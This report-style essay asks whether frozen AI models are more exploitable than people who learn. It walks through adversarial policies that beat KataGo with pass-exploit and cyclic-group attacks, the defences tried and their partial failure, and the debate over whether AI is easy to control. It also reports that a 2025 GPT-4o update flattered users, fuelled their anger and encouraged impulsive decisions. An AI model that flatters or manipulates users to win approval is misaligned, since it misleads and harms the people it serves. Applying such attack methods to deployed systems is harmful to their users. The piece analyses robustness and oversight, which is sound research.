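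Continual learning for large general-purpose models still seemed to be mainly a research topic in late 2026. Companies released these models as successive versions, and apparent learning between versions came mostly from memory, instructions and filters. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year to April 2025.

### When a frozen model loses more

Suppose a fake deadline costs a shopper £10 each time it works. A thousand people each see it once a week, fall for it the first three times and then recognize it. They lose £30,000 in total, all in the first three weeks.

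Suppose the same people let an assistant with frozen weights do their shopping, and the trick works on it every time. They lose £10,000 a week until the developer patches the model. If the patch takes two weeks, they lose £20,000, which is less than they would have lost by learning for themselves. If it takes a year, they lose £520,000.

If people need k tries to learn and meet the trick r times a week, the two losses are equal when the patch takes

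T = k / r

weeks. Here T is three weeks. If people shopped every day, r would be seven and the developer would have only three days. The number of shoppers and the cost of each mistake cancel out.

The result changes if the seller keeps altering the trick. Suppose a new version appears every three weeks. If people have to learn each version from scratch, they lose money every week, or £520,000 a year. A developer who patches each version in two weeks cuts that to about £350,000. But if people's first lesson protects them against all later versions, they lose only the original £30,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

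So the speed of learning matters less than how widely a lesson applies. People don't always apply their lessons widely. Someone who ignores banners on a news site may still respond to the same offer in a game. The Go experiments measured how widely a program's lessons apply.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with search, examining possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in "visits". With a few thousand visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

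In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go AI. The attacker started with no knowledge of Go and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run any position through KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the weights.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the official scoring still favoured the attacker, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

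The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different attack. The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own. The attacker then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

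This "cyclic" attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. More search helped KataGo, and 500,000 visits were enough for it to find a winning move in eight of ten lost positions studied. But in all five positions tested from games KataGo had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move even with a billion.

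The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and a public version ranked at about a novice's level after more than 2,300 games online. The attacker wins only by exploiting a flaw in this kind of opponent.

Another of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a popular Go server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. A human opponent would probably have become suspicious by the third game, but the bot had no way to learn from one game to the next.

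### What the defences missed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 percent more training, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same trick.

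In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was Wu's, after more than a year of such training. The second had nine rounds, in each of which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The third replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, the type used in language models, because the original type builds up its view of the board from small patches and so might misjudge large rings.

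| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Wu's training positions, May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Wu's training positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
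| Same | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks high because the transformer program had little training. Most of the attacker's computing power went into the original attack, and adapting that attack took less than training the program it beat.

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the arms race won only 4 percent of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. But training protected KataGo mainly against the attacks it had already met. The cyclic attacks differ in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, and a human player would hardly notice the difference. The new "gift" attack led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing.

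Defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. In ordinary games at 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo beat the program from the arms race 66 percent of the time. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so a shortage of attacks to train on limited the defence. Tseng and colleagues infer that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. They also suggest defences that update the program while attackers are probing it, which would mean giving up frozen weights.

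Later work suggests the same. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines transformer layers with the kind KataGo usually uses. In 720 games against the cyclic attacker, the attack succeeded less often against this network than against one without transformer layers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several training methods in another two-player game. Almost all the programs trained in two-player games were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a new attacker eventually beat every program in more than half of its games.

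### How people handle the same attack

Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could defend against these attacks "virtually 100% of the time". Against the cyclic attack, the player only has to capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for only a few months might find the saving move.

These are expert judgements of what people would do, and neither study had people lose to the attack repeatedly to see how fast they learned. The attackers had also never trained against people. Nobody can freeze a human player and play millions of games against the copy, so people might have blind spots that this kind of training would find. The companies in earlier sections come closest to this when they test products on millions of customers, and they have found many such weaknesses.

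KataGo is also at a disadvantage compared with a language model because no one can tell it to watch out for rings. Its network receives the current board and recent moves, whereas a language model can take a written warning into account, so a developer who knows about a trick has a quick partial remedy. But Go allows an attacker only a limited set of moves, while a conversation can contain anything. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to be an easy place to build a robust system.

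### One fix for every copy

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers have far more influence over AI models than anyone has over a person. During training, developers can calculate how a small change to each weight would alter the model's output and adjust all the weights to bring the output closer to what they want, which no parent or teacher can do to a brain. They can also run the same experiment thousands of times from the same starting point.

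In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects a common comparison between AI training and human evolution, partly because most of what animals learned during their lives died with them. He was writing about how fast AI abilities might grow, but the point also applies to learning to resist manipulative tricks. Each new generation of teenagers has to learn about junk food marketing again, whereas a developer can keep every known trick in the training data for the next model. A new model could start with experience of more tricks than any person meets in a lifetime.

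OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of ChatGPT shows how quickly a fix can spread. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The update praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

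No law in this report has changed a product for so many people so quickly. The first measure that cut smoking in the United States came 17 years after good evidence of harm. But this was an easy case. OpenAI had a better version ready to restore, while the cyclic weakness appeared in every strong version of KataGo that the researchers tested and in several other Go programs. Users could also see the flattery easily, whereas a trick that made a shopping assistant overpay by 3 percent could go unnoticed for months.

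### One exploit for every copy

The critics' main reply is that copying helps attackers too. In an invented example, a trick costs £1 million to find and earns £10 per user per week. The attacker would need almost two years to recover the money from an assistant with 1,000 users, but would earn £10 million in the first week from one with a million users. A human population doesn't offer the same return, because a trick that works on one person may fail on the next.

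Using different models limits the damage. Without practice against them, the cyclic attacker won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. But the human expert also beat Leela Zero, so a person who understands a trick can apply it to other systems more easily than the program that found it can.

Anyone with a copy of a frozen model, or enough access to query it, can also practice attacking it, trying thousands of approaches while the model learns nothing from them. A company that runs its own model can watch for this and block the account. KataGo's developer can't, because anyone can download the program.

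Critics also doubt that access to the weights gives as much control as Belrose and Pope think. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having a model's weights is far from understanding what happens inside it, and that research on this is slow. Pope and Belrose can answer that their argument is about training, which works without such understanding. KataGo is a fair test of that answer, because its developer, Wu, had full access to the weights, knew exactly what the trick was and trained against it, yet only partly removed the weakness. In a discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, one reader compared such fixes to squeezing a balloon. Still, Wu devoted well under 1 percent of KataGo's training games to the problem, and Wang and colleagues think much more training might make attacks impractical to find.

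Some optimists see people's success in tricking AI models as evidence that people are in control. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* points out that it takes a human to get a model past its safeguards. That may reassure someone worried about a model acting on its own, but it doesn't help a customer whose shopping assistant has done what a seller wanted.

### Does the developer act as the regulator?

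Like a regulator, a developer can protect everyone at once, and it can do so much faster because it needs no vote or court case. Britain's gambling regulator can order every licensed company to slow its slot games, but a developer usually can't change sellers' behaviour, so it has to make its own model harder to fool.

A developer's incentive to fix a weakness depends on who the weakness harms. If a trick makes a model produce something that embarrasses the developer or exposes it to a lawsuit, the developer has good reason to fix the weakness quickly. If the trick makes an assistant buy an overpriced kettle, the customer loses the money, and the developer suffers only if customers notice and leave. A developer that earned a commission on the kettle would gain from leaving the weakness alone.

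In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI was both developer and seller. The update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may exploit quirks in the people who evaluate them. In this report's terms, the flattery was an exploit of people's wish for approval, and training produced it without anyone at the company asking for it.

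OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. A video app makes the same kind of mistake when it keeps whatever raises viewing time. OpenAI later admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

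The company acted despite its own favourable test results because the problem was obvious and users complained publicly. A model that became slightly more flattering with each update might never provoke such complaints, and it would keep scoring well in the same tests. Outsiders would struggle to prove the change without seeing those tests. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act might give courts and regulators access to them, if the final law covers chatbots.
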